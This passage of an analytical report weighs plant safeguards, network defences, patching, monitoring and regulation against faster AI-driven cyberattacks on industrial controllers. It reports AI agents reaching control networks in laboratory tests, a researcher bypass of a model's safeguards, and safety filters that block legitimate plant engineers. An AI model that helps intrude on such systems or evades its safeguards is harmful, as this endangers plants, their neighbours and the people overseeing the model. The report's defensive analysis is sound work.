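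Idaho National Laboratory says that engineered controls act "directly at the physical and algorithmic levels" and guarantee that unacceptable consequences are prevented or limited. No device with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) above zero can guarantee this. An algorithmic control, such as a software rule that refuses dangerous commands, is worth having, but it gets no credit in the risk calculation if it runs on a controller the intruder has taken over.

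The laboratory has drawn on decades of assessing real systems, which gives the method a better foundation than theory alone. The published descriptions do not compare accidents or successful attacks at plants that use it and plants that do not. Serious attacks are rare, so such a comparison would take a very long time. The cost of the method depends mostly on when it is applied. Discussing the size of a pump takes an hour before the company orders it, but changing the size afterwards may require a shutdown and a new pump. The consultancy 1898 & Co. helped write the implementation guide and has an interest in selling the approach, but that interest does not affect whether the physical reasoning is sound.

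Inherently safer design takes that reasoning furthest, because it aims to remove the hazard so that no safeguard has to control it. Chemical engineers practised it before cyberattacks were a concern. A company can keep less of a dangerous substance on site, use a milder one, or run the process at a lower pressure. HSE asks companies to consider inherent safety before they turn to high-integrity protective systems, and to favour simple technology over complex. Marszal, in *Security PHA review for analyzing process plant vulnerability to cyberattack*, gives the example of piping rated for a higher pressure than the pump can produce.

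If the designers of the example vessel had built it to withstand more than the highest pressure the steam could create, opening the steam valve fully would spoil the batch but not burst the vessel. The number of attacks would then hardly matter in that scenario. This protection comes from the physics of the equipment, so engineers can confirm it with a calculation and a pressure test without waiting for accident statistics.

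Thicker steel costs more, and an owner can seldom replace the vessels in a working plant for this reason alone. Changes can also move the danger elsewhere. A company that stores less of a toxic chemical may need more deliveries, each of which could cause a spill. A design also stays safe only while its assumptions hold, and these can fail if corrosion thins the steel or a later engineer installs a stronger pump. Still, for a new plant, this kind of design is the best protection against attackers whose abilities nobody can forecast. An existing plant will usually have to rely on added safeguards.

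### Safeguards that do not depend on quick reactions

In Booz Allen's laboratory, an AI model went from the outer perimeter to the control network in 16 minutes. A safeguard that needs a person to notice a problem, understand it and act has to keep up with an attack that fast. The table compares five safeguards on this point.

| Safeguard | Does it depend on how fast defenders react? | What can make it fail |
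|---|---|---|
| Relief device | No | A blockage, missed tests, or an upset beyond its design |
| Hardwired trip | No | A stuck valve, a failed sensor, or a bypass left in place |
| Physical write protection | No, while the switch is set | Staff leave it open, or a harmful change arrives during approved work |
| Separate SIS network | No, while it stays separate | A new cable, an infected laptop or a careless contractor |
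| Manual operation | Yes | False readings, too few staff, or a process that moves too fast |

Relief devices and hardwired trips respond directly to pressure, so they work the same way whether an intruder took 16 minutes or 16 months to get in. Both need maintenance, and staff can disable them, as they did at the alumina plant.

Physical write protection, such as the key switch on the Saudi plant's safety controllers, works only if somebody has set it beforehand. It has no standard PFD because it fails mostly through people's habits, but an owner can estimate one. If 5 of 100 random checks found the switch set to allow changes, the protection would be missing about 5 percent of the time and could reduce successful changes by a factor of 20 at most. An intruder who can wait until the switch allows changes would succeed more often than that average suggests. Write protection also covers only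 the program, so a controller running the correct program will still take the wrong action if it acts on a false reading.

A separate SIS network reduces *q*, the chance that an intruder in the control system also reaches the safety system. It works because the two networks are not connected, and an AI agent cannot use persuasion or computation to get around a missing connection. People can weaken this separation through work they do for good reasons. Cusimano and Gale point to contractors, who often have high privileges and may bring in insecure laptops or portable media. Separation also makes some of the plant's work less convenient, although a one-way gateway can still show operators the safety system's condition.

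None of these four safeguards prevents a shutdown, and for a water utility the shutdown itself may be the harm. In that case, manual operation is often the only safeguard that helps, and it kept short several of the outages described earlier.

Manual operation is a much less reliable way to stop an accident, because a falsified screen may give the operator no reason to act. A pressure gauge mounted on the vessel helps, but only if someone reads it in time.

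HSE (2019) warned that attackers can also affect operation, maintenance and emergency response through systems other than the controls, such as electrical power, telephones, radios, and the databases that hold procedures and work permits. A crew that plans to run the plant by hand therefore needs printed procedures and a way to communicate without the plant's network. It also needs enough trained people, which is expensive at sites that companies automated to reduce staff.

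Whether people can act in time depends on how fast the process changes. If the pressure in the example vessel rose by 0.1 bar a minute, the operator would have half an hour between the alarm at 7 bar and the relief valve's limit at 10 bar. At 1 bar a minute, the operator would have three minutes. An owner can measure the crew's response time in a drill by hiding the control room's readings and timing how long the crew takes to find the fault and close the steam valve by hand. If that takes ten minutes, manual operation shouldn't be counted as a safeguard against the faster rise, although the same crew may be able to restart the plant by hand the next day.

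## Network defences against faster attackers

Relief valves and hardwired trips limit the harm after an intruder has taken over a plant's computers. Network defences work earlier, by keeping the intruder out or detecting them before the process is in danger. In the August 2026 advisory on Siemens controllers, the NSA and four other agencies asked owners to list their controllers, take them off the internet, divide their networks, restrict access, install security updates and watch for unusual activity. Taking a controller off the internet stops an intruder even when no one is watching. Monitoring helps only if someone responds to an alarm in time, and AI agents shorten the time available to respond.

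### Listing the controllers

An inventory records every controller, its software version and what it connects to. The NSA also asks owners to compare the software with a trusted backup copy and to find every workstation that can program a controller. Although the inventory doesn't block attacks itself, the other defences depend on it, because owners won't set passwords, install updates or write firewall rules for a controller they haven't listed.

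Most companies lack a complete inventory of their connected devices. Honeywell, which sells control systems and security products, surveyed more than 600 industrial security leaders and found that 88 percent called their programmes mature but only 21 percent had a complete inventory (gHale, 2026, *Visibility Key to Reducing Security Risk*). In another survey, 68 percent of critical infrastructure leaders could not see every connected asset (Pogorelec, 2026, *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment*). Companies that think their inventory is complete may also be wrong, because they can't count devices they don't know about.

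An office can find its computers by scanning the network, but a scan can overload an old industrial controller. Plant staff therefore often monitor existing traffic instead, then walk the site to find devices that rarely communicate. In *You Can't Patch a Running Plant*, Solsona Zea, Moreno González and Stockinger (2026), who work for the industrial network security firm infraone, warn of the "one undocumented PLC in a cabinet" that controls half the plant. They write that an owner with a current list of devices can tell within hours which sites a new flaw affects.

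### Taking controllers off the internet

Anyone in the world can try to connect to a controller that has a public internet address. If the owner removes that address, even a faster attacker must first break into something else to reach the controller. The July attacks on American water systems hit controllers with public addresses.

Owners who search for exposed devices can still miss some. *CISA Alert*, from Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected equipment, reports that CISA identified cellular modems as commonly overlooked. A remote pump station may connect through a modem whose address belongs to the mobile operator, so a scan of the utility's own addresses will not find it. CISA's advisory asks owners to pass its instructions on to their contractors, who may have installed the modem.

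Censys counted more than 145,000 exposed industrial systems worldwide in 2024, including 48,000 in the United States, according to SecurityWeek's *ICS Security*. That count is old and gives only a rough idea of the scale. *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks* (Cheek, 2026) points out that counts of one manufacturer's exposed controllers all differ.

### Zones, conduits and one-way links

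The industrial security standard IEC 62443 divides a plant into zones of equipment with similar security needs. Any connection between two zones is called a conduit, and the owner has to justify and control it. In the example plant, the safety instrumented system (SIS) would be one zone, the ordinary controllers and operators' screens another, and the office a third. A firewall on each conduit would allow only the traffic on an approved list.

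CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) applies a related idea from office security, zero trust, in which no user or device gets access merely because it is already inside the network. The guidance includes zones and conduits, according to Virtualization Review's *Federal Zero Trust Guide Puts OT Security Under IT Scrutiny* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and Partners Publish Zero Trust Guidance For OT Security* adds that owners cannot simply copy the office version, because plants have old equipment and must keep running. Many old controllers cannot run software that checks who is connecting (Capra, Forbes and colleagues, *Critical Infrastructure Under Attack*, 2026), but a firewall in front of the controller can do the checking.

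The boundary between the office and plant networks probably matters most. TXOne Networks, which sells industrial security, surveyed 200 executives for its *Annual OT/ICS Cybersecurity Report* (2026). In the survey, 96 percent of OT incidents came from a compromise of office IT. Intruders crossed into the plant in 56 percent of incidents, and the plant suffered collateral damage in another 40 percent.

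Some evidence suggests that dividing a network into segments helps. Summarising Dragos' work on intrusions, the SANS Institute reports that attackers moved quickly through undivided networks, while the same intrusions were "slower, louder, and easier to manage" in well-designed ones. It does not report how long the intrusions took. In Booz Allen's laboratory test, segmentation also slowed the AI models or set off alerts. If a firewall only slows an intruder, someone still has to use the extra time to respond.

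A one-way gateway does not have this weakness, because it has a transmitter on the plant side, a receiver on the office side and nothing that could carry a command back. Waterfall Security's *How to Apply the NCSC/CISA 2026 Guidance* explains that official guidance favours a "push-only" design, in which the plant sends data out and accepts no unsolicited connections. An owner can set this up with a firewall, but the protection then depends on the firewall's software and settings. Waterfall sells one-way gateways and so has a commercial interest in this comparison, but the difference is real.

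A contractor cannot repair a controller through a one-way gateway. If the owner adds a second connection for repairs, an intruder can try to get in through it. People can also carry malicious software past any gateway. Capra and colleagues write that at one global manufacturer, USB devices that insiders had brought in accounted for 60 percent of the incidents whose origin had been unknown.

### Restricting access

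The NSA recommends a password on every controller, a second login factor for all remote access, and rules that let only approved engineering workstations program the controllers. A password stopped the attempted attack on the Monterrey water utility, and Polish operators' computers survived where staff had replaced the default password.

Every year, the SANS Institute, an American security training company, surveys people who work in industrial security. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) covers 330 respondents. Half of those who had suffered an incident reported unauthorised access from outside. At most 13 percent of all respondents had fully introduced controls such as recording remote sessions or approving each one live, and 31 percent had no central list of their remote access points. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026)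 covers the next survey, of nearly 700 people. Compromised logins that worked in both office and plant tied with ransomware as the most common type of incident, at 31 percent each.

Companies that sell security products sponsored both surveys. Acronis distributes the 2025 report, and Claroty's *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* lists Claroty, an industrial security company, as a sponsor of the later one. People who answer such surveys are probably more interested in security than staff at the average plant, so security across the industry may be worse than the results suggest.

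A faster attacker gains little against a login that limits attempts. If a remote gateway allows five attempts per account every 15 minutes, a person and an AI agent can each make at most 480 attempts a day on an account. The limit should be on the gateway and not on the operator's screen, where it could lock out an operator who mistypes a password during an emergency. The limit does not stop an attacker with stolen credentials, and the Triton group also intercepted second-factor codes.

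A slow human decision can be harmless when the control room approves remote sessions live, because an intruder posing as a contractor has to wait for approval just as the real contractor would. When a person must instead approve cutting a connection, the intruder keeps working while the person decides.

### Waiting for a chance to patch

A patch closes one way in by removing a known flaw. The NSA asks owners to test every patch away from the plant, then install critical ones as soon as possible, starting with controllers that face the internet or sit in the buffer zone. But a plant may not be able to install a patch promptly. Solsona Zea and colleagues write that maintenance windows can be months apart or come once a year, during the annual shutdown.

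They also report that the time attackers take to exploit a flaw fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to less than a day in 2026. These figures are not specific to controllers, but a simple model shows how such a change would affect a plant that patches once a year. The model assumes that flaws become public at random times, a patch is ready at once, and the plant installs it at the next shutdown.

| Time attackers need | Average exposure, yearly patching | Average exposure, patching every 14 days |
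|---|---|---|
| Six months | 46 days | None |
| One month | 154 days | None |
| One day | 182 days | 6 days |

A plant that patches once a year has already lost most of the protection of patching when attackers need a month to exploit a new flaw. Cutting that month to a day adds only about four weeks of exposure. An office that patches every two weeks goes from no exposure to some. Further gains in attackers' speed therefore weaken patching more in offices than at plants, because plants were already patching too slowly.

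Executives' answers about patching are hard to compare. TXOne Networks' latest survey found that 90 percent of organisations install security updates frequently. Its 2024 report, which covered 150 executives, found that 85 percent did not patch regularly, according to SecurityWeek's *Organizations Still Not Patching OT Due to Disruption Concerns*. The difference is probably due to a different question or sample, because companies are unlikely to have changed that much so quickly. Only 24 percent of organisations in the latest survey covered more than nine-tenths of their equipment, which is a more useful figure.

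Dragos found that 26 percent of industrial security advisories in 2025 came with no patch or other remedy from the manufacturer. It also judged that only 2 percent of the flaws relevant to industrial systems needed immediate action. SANS Institute likewise says mature sites prioritise patches by risk and install them during planned maintenance. However, that 2 percent could rise if AI makes it easy to exploit flaws that attackers previously ignored. Owners of equipment that cannot be patched have to rely on firewall rules and on switching off functions the plant does not use.

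### Monitoring and the time it takes to respond

Monitoring software watches a copy of the network's traffic. It spends weeks learning what is normal at that plant, then raises an alarm when something unusual happens. One warning sign the NSA suggests looking for is a configuration change with no matching work order. A disguised attack script may look like ordinary software, but the changes it makes will not have a work order unless the intruder has also got into the system that issues work orders.

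Few companies have enough visibility for this to work everywhere. Muncaster reports that 13 percent of respondents in 2026 had full visibility from an intruder's first entry to the effect on the process, the same share as in 2025. In Christopher's 2025 figures, visibility was lower closer to the process. Twenty percent of respondents had full visibility of site-wide supervision at level 3, but only 10 percent had it at level 2, where the operators' screens are.

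Detection is slow compared with how fast an AI agent can act. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 34 percent of the 696 respondents to the 2026 survey had suffered an incident, and that they detected 41 percent of incidents within 24 hours. Zorz compares this with "more than half" in 2025, but Christopher's report for that year gives 49 percent. Only about 237 respondents in 2026 and 73 in 2025 had incidents, so chance could easily explain the eight-point drop. The evidence that detection got slower is therefore weak, but it did not speed up to match the new attackers.

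In 2025, victims contained about 65 percent of incidents within a day of detecting them. At most 49 percent of incidents can have been both detected within a day and contained within a day after that, and a quarter took more than a week just to detect. These figures do not support SANS's conclusion that companies detect and contain incidents within 48 hours on average.

Dragos reports that companies with comprehensive visibility detected and contained ransomware in an average of 5 days, compared with 42 days across the industry. Dragos, which sells such monitoring, attributes the difference to visibility. But companies that pay for monitoring probably also have more staff and better-divided networks, so monitoring may explain only part of the gap. Dragos also describes the 42 days as the time intruders spent in the network, which may not be quite the same as the time taken to detect and contain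 ransomware.

*Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight* (Medairy and Turner, 2026) reports that an automated attacker took over a whole network domain (a group of computers under common accounts) in six minutes, while a traditional security team took 45 minutes to get from the first alert to the incident commander's approval. These are a vendor's figures, from research for a Booz Allen product that simulates AI attackers. Medairy and Turner do not give the number of runs, and the target was an office-style domain rather than a plant.

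| Clock | Time | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacker, Booz Allen's domain test | 6 minutes | Control of one domain |
| AI model, Booz Allen's industrial laboratory | 16 minutes | Outer perimeter to control network, one run |
| Approval, Booz Allen's domain test | 45 minutes | First alert to permission to act |
| Detection, SANS 2026 | Within 24 hours for 41% of incidents | Real industrial incidents |
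| Containment, Dragos | 5 days on average | Ransomware at companies with full visibility |
| Patching | Months to a year | Wait for a maintenance window |

A day is 90 times as long as the 16-minute run, so the agent could finish before anyone saw the first alert, even if the owner cut approval from 45 minutes to five. But an attacker who aims to damage equipment has more to do after reaching the control network. Defenders have more chances to detect an intruder who still needs to learn how the process works, as the group at the small Polish heat plant did for 11 days. Monitoring is much less useful against an attacker who only wants to stop a controller.

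### Why plants hesitate to block automatically

Offices partly solve the problem of faster attackers by letting security software act without human approval. When the software suspects a laptop has been compromised, it disconnects the laptop from the network, and the user loses an hour's work if the suspicion was wrong. Solsona Zea and colleagues warn that disconnecting a plant's controller in this way could halt a filling line or shut down a reactor.

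If the software isolates the controller on the steam valve, the operator can no longer see the pressure or change the set point. If the pressure reading also reaches the controller over the network, the controller may keep using the last value it received and leave the valve open while the pressure rises. The SIS should then trip the plant, but the security software will have caused a demand on the SIS, which engineers try to keep rare.

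Software that automatically isolates controllers could interrupt a plant more often for false alarms than for real attacks, because real attacks are so uncommon. If it wrongly isolated a controller four times a year and a real attack came once in 20 years (invented figures), the plant would suffer 80 needless interruptions for every attack. An intruder could also cause a shutdown by deliberately triggering the software.

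Automatic responses are safer on systems further from the physical process. At the large Polish heat plant, security software on ordinary computers stopped the file destruction without waiting for approval. Medairy and Turner propose sorting responses by risk in advance. Software would quarantine suspicious files on its own, one person would confirm before a login is revoked, and people would make the riskiest decisions themselves, following triggers agreed beforehand. In a plant, software could reasonably end a remote session or cut the link to the office, as long as the local controllers keep running. Only 12 percent of respondents to the 2025 SANS survey had installed or expanded automated response tools for OT in the previous year.

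Cutting the link to the office network works only if the plant can run without it. The isolation plan in NCSC's *Secure connectivity for operational technology* is meant for this. Owners may discover too late how their plant depends on the office. According to Capra and colleagues, the pipeline still worked during the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, but the operators shut it down because they could no longer safely monitor or measure the flow.

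Zorz reports that every security chief who answered the SANS survey expected the plant to keep running through a complete compromise of office IT. Among the 696 practitioners, however, only 15 percent said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40 percent did not know. Both groups may be right, because running a plant by hand is harder than running it on automatic controls isolated from office IT. A planned test in which staff disconnect the office for a day would show whether a particular plant can keep running without it.

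### What AI gives defenders

Defenders can use the same agents to rehearse attacks. In summer 2025, Anthropic and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, tried this on a simulated water treatment plant. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how researchers asked Claude in plain language to reproduce a known type of attack, so that they could change the defences and rerun the attack to check whether the change worked. PNNL estimates that reproducing the attack took three hours instead of several weeks, though nobody reported timing human experts on the same job.

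PNNL (2026) adds that the attack had more than 100 steps, and describes the three hours as the time needed to defend against it. Anthropic describes them as the time needed to reconstruct the attack, which is a smaller achievement. Anthropic's description is probably more accurate, because IT Brew's *ALOHA tool uses GenAI to emulate adversaries* (2026) reports that the researchers were still working to enable their tool to fix flaws. The article also notes that the tool could help attackers.

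Cheap rehearsals would still meet a need. In the 2026 SANS survey, only 14 percent of leaders said they routinely ran technical tests such as simulated attacks, although Zorz cautions that the leadership sample was small. Rehearsing on an isolated simulation also avoids any risk to a running process.

AI also finds flaws quickly. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected companies early access to its Mythos model to search for them, and according to Medairy and Turner, the project found roughly 10,000 serious flaws in its first month. Dragos has joined and is searching its own monitoring products for flaws.

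After a flaw is found, the manufacturer must write a fix, the owner must test it with the plant's other equipment, and staff must wait for a shutdown to install it. If a plant can install 10 updates at each yearly shutdown and its suppliers issue 12 a year, its backlog grows by two a year. If AI doubles the number of updates to 24, the backlog grows by 14 a year, even if AI also writes every fix instantly. A published fix can also show attackers where the flaw is, so a plant that cannot install it may be worse off than before.

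AI can probably help owners more with work that needs no shutdown, such as matching new advisories to the inventory or checking firewall rules for mistakes. Many companies seem to have started with detection instead. Muncaster reports that a third of respondents are using AI or automation to make up for staff shortages, most commonly to detect threats and anomalies in real time. This shortens detection but not the 45 minutes that approval takes.

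### Which measures hold up best

The table ranks the measures by how much protection they lose as attackers speed up, from least to most. The order is a judgement, since nobody has measured all of them against the same attackers.

| Rank | Measure | Does it prevent access or need a timely response? | What a faster attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Removal from the internet | Prevents direct access | Almost nothing |
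| 2 | One-way links | Prevent commands from passing | Almost nothing |
| 3 | Access control | Prevents access without a valid login | Little, if the system limits attempts |
| 4 | Firewalls between zones | Prevent some access and delay the rest | The delay gives defenders less time |
| 5 | Inventory | Neither, but the other measures need it | An outdated list causes harm sooner |
| 6 | Patching | Prevents the use of a known flaw, if done in time | A great deal, much of it already lost at plants that patch yearly |
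| 7 | Monitoring | Needs a timely response | The attack may be over before anyone acts |

Inventory ranks fifth on this list, but owners have to do it early because they cannot disconnect a modem they do not know about.

Many practitioners would object that attackers' speed hardly matters yet, because most sites lack basic protections. Solsona Zea and colleagues write that AI will change how soon industrial sites need security measures, but not which ones they need. The July attacks on poorly protected water systems support this view. The group gives no figures for its claim that most OT networks lack proper segmentation, but the surveys of inventory and remote access make it believable.

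This objection is a good reason to doubt vendors who put faster response first. It also fits the ranking, where the top measures are mostly the old basics. But Solsona Zea and colleagues expect the basics to take most companies several years across all their sites, and some of that work has to wait for shutdowns. Passive monitoring equipment can often be installed while the plant is running. Dedicated OT detection tools caught 38 percent of the incidents in the 2026 SANS survey, more than any other method. For an old plant between shutdowns, monitoring may therefore be worth buying early even though it ranks last, especially if staff have agreed in advance who may cut the office link at night.

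## Rules for plants and limits on AI models

Chemical companies in the United States have no general federal duty to protect their controllers against intruders, although the highest-risk sites had one until 2023. Companies in Europe and Britain have more duties, but only some of the laws there connect a cyberattack with an explosion or a toxic release. The table shows the law as of late 2026.

| Rule | Who must act | Status | Cyberattack as a cause of accidents |
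|---|---|---|---|
| US chemical facility security programme (CFATS) | About 3,200 high-risk sites | Lapsed in July 2023 | Covered by a standard on cyber security |
| OSHA process safety standard | Sites with large amounts of listed chemicals | In force | Not named |
| EPA Risk Management Program | Sites whose releases could harm neighbours | In force, but EPA proposes to cut it back | Not named |
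| US incident reporting rule (CIRCIA) | Organisations in 16 critical sectors, final scope unpublished | Under White House review in November | Reporting only |
| EU Seveso III directive | Sites with large amounts of dangerous substances | In force | Not named, but the list of causes is open |
| EU NIS2 directive | Medium-sized and large chemical companies | In force through national laws | Requires security, not accident analysis |
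| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products, including controllers | Reporting from September 2026, most duties from December 2027 | Addresses flaws in products |
| British major accident rules (COMAH) | Much the same sites as Seveso | In force | Covered in the regulator's guidance |

### What American plants must do

*Chemical Security*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) programme worked. CISA picked about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities, mainly by the amounts and concentrations of dangerous chemicals they held. Each chosen facility had to write a security plan that met 18 standards, including one on cyber security. Inspectors were to visit every two years, and CISA could order an owner to correct faults.

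The House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to renew the programme, but Axios (2023) reported that Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, and the legal authority ran out. Owners now decide for themselves how much security they need. CISA still offers them ChemLock, a free voluntary service, but the agency's active staff for the chemical sector fell from 214 to 52 in a year, and it has cut back site assessments and help with incidents.

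Nobody has measured how the lapse affected plant security. CISA has not assessed the effects, and GAO could not review the old inspection data because CISA no longer keeps them in an accessible form. The belief that plants became less secure therefore rests on the judgement of officials and industry representatives.

Those people worry most about the loss of staff vetting. CISA had been checking about 500,000 people against the terrorist watchlist for about $500,000 a year. Vetting matters more if plants come to rely on physical safeguards against AI agents, because a person on site can turn a key switch. GAO recommended a voluntary replacement, but CISA did not agree.

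Two older safety rules remain in force. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, requires companies to analyse how their processes could go wrong, update that analysis every five years and maintain their safety equipment. EPA's Risk Management Program adds duties to protect people outside the plant. Neither rule names cyberattack among the causes a company must consider, but both require companies to consider what happens if their controls fail. OSHA also expects equipment to follow recognised good engineering practice, which includes the SIS standard IEC 61511 and its security assessment. An inspector can therefore ask for the assessment, but has a weaker case than if the rules explicitly required it.

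EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), proposed in February, would change amendments made in 2024, including those on analysing safer technology and alternatives. The proposal is meant to reduce the burden on companies and contains little about attackers. The law firm Spencer Fane (2026) wrote in August that the comment period had closed and that it expected a final rule later in the year. If the proposal loosens the requirement to analyse alternatives, owners will have less legal reason to consider inherently safer design, which protects a vessel however capable the attacker is.

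Cybersecurity rules are generally lacking, but a Coast Guard regulation that took effect in July 2025 sets security requirements for some port facilities, including chemical terminals.

Most plants are also not yet required to report attacks to CISA. A 2022 law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, gave the agency until October 2025 to finish a reporting rule. The rule reached the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). Companies would have 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* says the proposed version would cover an estimated 316,244 organisations. Many commenters asked for a narrower scope, and the law leaves it to CISA to decide which organisations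 are covered, as Chemical Facility Security News' *CISA Sends CIRCIA Reporting Final Rule to OMB* (2026) notes.

The 72-hour period would start when a company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. It would not have started at the Saudi refinery in June 2017, where specialists blamed a mechanical failure, or at the small Polish heat plant, where the owner blamed contractors. The rule would help CISA connect attacks that victims recognise, which is useful when one group hits dozens of sites, but it cannot make up for missing network records.

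Congress has also not passed a long-term renewal of a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Paul, who now chairs the responsible committee, wants a renewal to include a provision on speech.

### Europe and Britain

The EU's Seveso III directive of 2012 applies to sites based on the chemicals they hold, as CFATS did. Operators of the more dangerous sites must write a safety report on what could trigger a major accident, and review it at least every five years. The directive mentions operational, external and natural causes. An attack fits easily under external causes, but the directive does not mention attacks explicitly, so whether a report covers them depends largely on what national inspectors ask for.

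NIS2, an EU cyber security directive from 2022, applies to companies mainly based on their size. Medium-sized and large chemical companies must manage the risks to their networks, give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. A company with 40 employees, a modest turnover and a large store of chlorine could fall under Seveso but outside NIS2, unless its government includes it. A larger company could comply with both without covering attackers in its safety report or the effects of a wrong command on a reactor in its security plan.

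Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. From December 2027, new products must meet security requirements, and manufacturers must supply security updates, normally for at least five years. This should improve the controllers that plants buy in 2028, but it does much less for those already installed, which may run for another decade.

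After leaving the EU, Britain kept the Seveso duties in the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH). In its guidance on control system security, HSE treats a cyberattack as a possible cause of a major accident, a connection the directive leaves open, and asks for precautions in proportion to the consequences. The guidance is not law, so companies may meet their duties in another way, but HSE can enforce the safety duties themselves. Of the rules in the table, COMAH and this guidance together deal most directly with the danger to a chemical plant.

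Reporting an incident to a regulator does not necessarily help operators of other plants learn from it. *White House Launches Pilot Program in Texas* (Coker, 2026) mentions reports that Iranian hackers shut down a British power plant for several days in July 2026. Nobody had publicly named the plant, so other operators could not check whether their plants had the same weakness.

### The Texas water pilot

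After the summer's attacks, EPA may need more power over the security of water utilities than it has. Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky explain in the opinion article *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026) that EPA can require risk assessments and emergency plans, and can act on critical flaws in an emergency, but lacks clear authority to impose broad cyber security requirements. In 2023 it tried to impose them by reinterpreting existing rules, then withdrew the attempt after opposition from utilities and challenges in court. About 45,000 systems each serve 3,300 people or fewer, and many of them fall outside EPA's authority.

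The Trump administration has turned to voluntary help instead. Project Watershed 250, launched in San Antonio on 31 August 2026 and due to last six months, offers Texas utilities free security assessments, help with repairs and new defensive tools. *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems* (Sabin, 2026) lists 13 companies that provide services, including Microsoft, Google, Dragos, Forescout and the AI developer Reflection AI. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the companies would test utilities' defences and supply AI tools to the people who defend them, according to CyberScoop's *'Watershed 250' test program in Texas looks to private sector*.

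Organisers have not published any results. Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot*, the official launch announcement, reports more than 7,400 public water systems in Texas but does not give the number taking part. To reach them all in six months, the companies would have to start on about 285 a week, so most systems will presumably get no direct help. A dozen companies praised the project at its launch, but this is weak evidence of its value because the utilities they help may later become customers.

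Texas could measure the pilot's effect without much difficulty. It could count internet-reachable controllers at participating utilities before the pilot, at its end and six months later, and do the same at similar utilities that did not take part. Without that comparison, the figures would overstate the pilot's effect, because utilities that volunteer are probably better run than average and every utility had a reason to disconnect equipment after the July attacks anyway.

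AI developers also offer help outside Texas. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was working to widen access to Project Glasswing. It also promised the US government early access to new models, threat reports before publication and computing power for joint research. These measures help software makers and government testers more than a small waterworks. In BankInfoSecurity's *Mythos Shutdown Contains a Message* (2026), Victor Wieczorek of the security firm GuidePoint suggested that industrial security teams could use ordinary models for tedious work. He said his own team already uses them to write and analyse long reports. A utility with one part-time IT worker may benefit more from the hours this saves than from a longer list of security flaws.

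### The access order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. Three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving either version to foreign nationals, including those inside the United States (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at login, so it suspended both versions for everyone.

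The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says the method exposed only routine defensive work, and that every other model it tested, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. If it is right, though, the order did not keep this capability from attackers, because they could have downloaded Kimi K2.7 instead.

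The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

No public evidence shows that the order prevented an attack, and its clearest result was the better filter. The order lasted 18 days, about a tenth of the time by which open-weight models lag behind the leading closed models. Its harm is easier to see, because the organisations that used Mythos 5 to find flaws lost access to it for at least two weeks. Nationality is also a poor way to separate attackers from defenders of industrial equipment. Siemens and Schneider Electric, whose controllers run in many American plants, are European companies, and a ban on foreigners shuts out engineers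 who write the fixes.

Part of the difficulty was that developers and officials had no agreed way to judge how serious such a bypass is. Anthropic is drafting a scoring method with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It rates how much more a bypass lets the user do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could obtain it. The bypass in the June report would have scored low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests were sound.

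### What limits on the models can prevent

Open-weight models currently lag the most capable model by roughly half a year, so restricting that model's release can keep most attackers from using a model as capable for about that long. In that time, a water utility can take its controllers off the internet and a chemical company can audit its key switches, but repairs that can only be done during a yearly shutdown may have to wait longer.

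Refusals and filters can stop people who ask a commercial model for help with an attack. They did not stop the intruder at Monterrey, who used commercial models from before the Fable 5 safeguards. Stricter filters catch more attackers but also block more honest users. As an invented example, suppose that one in 10,000 requests about security is malicious, and that a filter catches 99 percent of those and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 of the 100 malicious ones and 9,999 legitimate ones. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, and the June change made false alarms more common in routine programming. The filters are likely to block plant engineers too, because an engineer checking whether a controller is exposed asks much the same questions as an attacker looking for a target.

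Monitoring for misuse takes longer but can draw on more evidence. A single question about a pump controller is weak evidence of misuse, but an account that studies one utility after another over several weeks stands out. The developer can then close the account and warn the utilities. Monitoring is too slow to stop an attack that takes minutes, but it could catch an intruder who spends weeks preparing.

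These limits do not affect attackers who run open-weight models privately or attacks that need no AI. Most of the July attacks on water systems may not have needed AI.

### Deadlines, free help or controls at the developers

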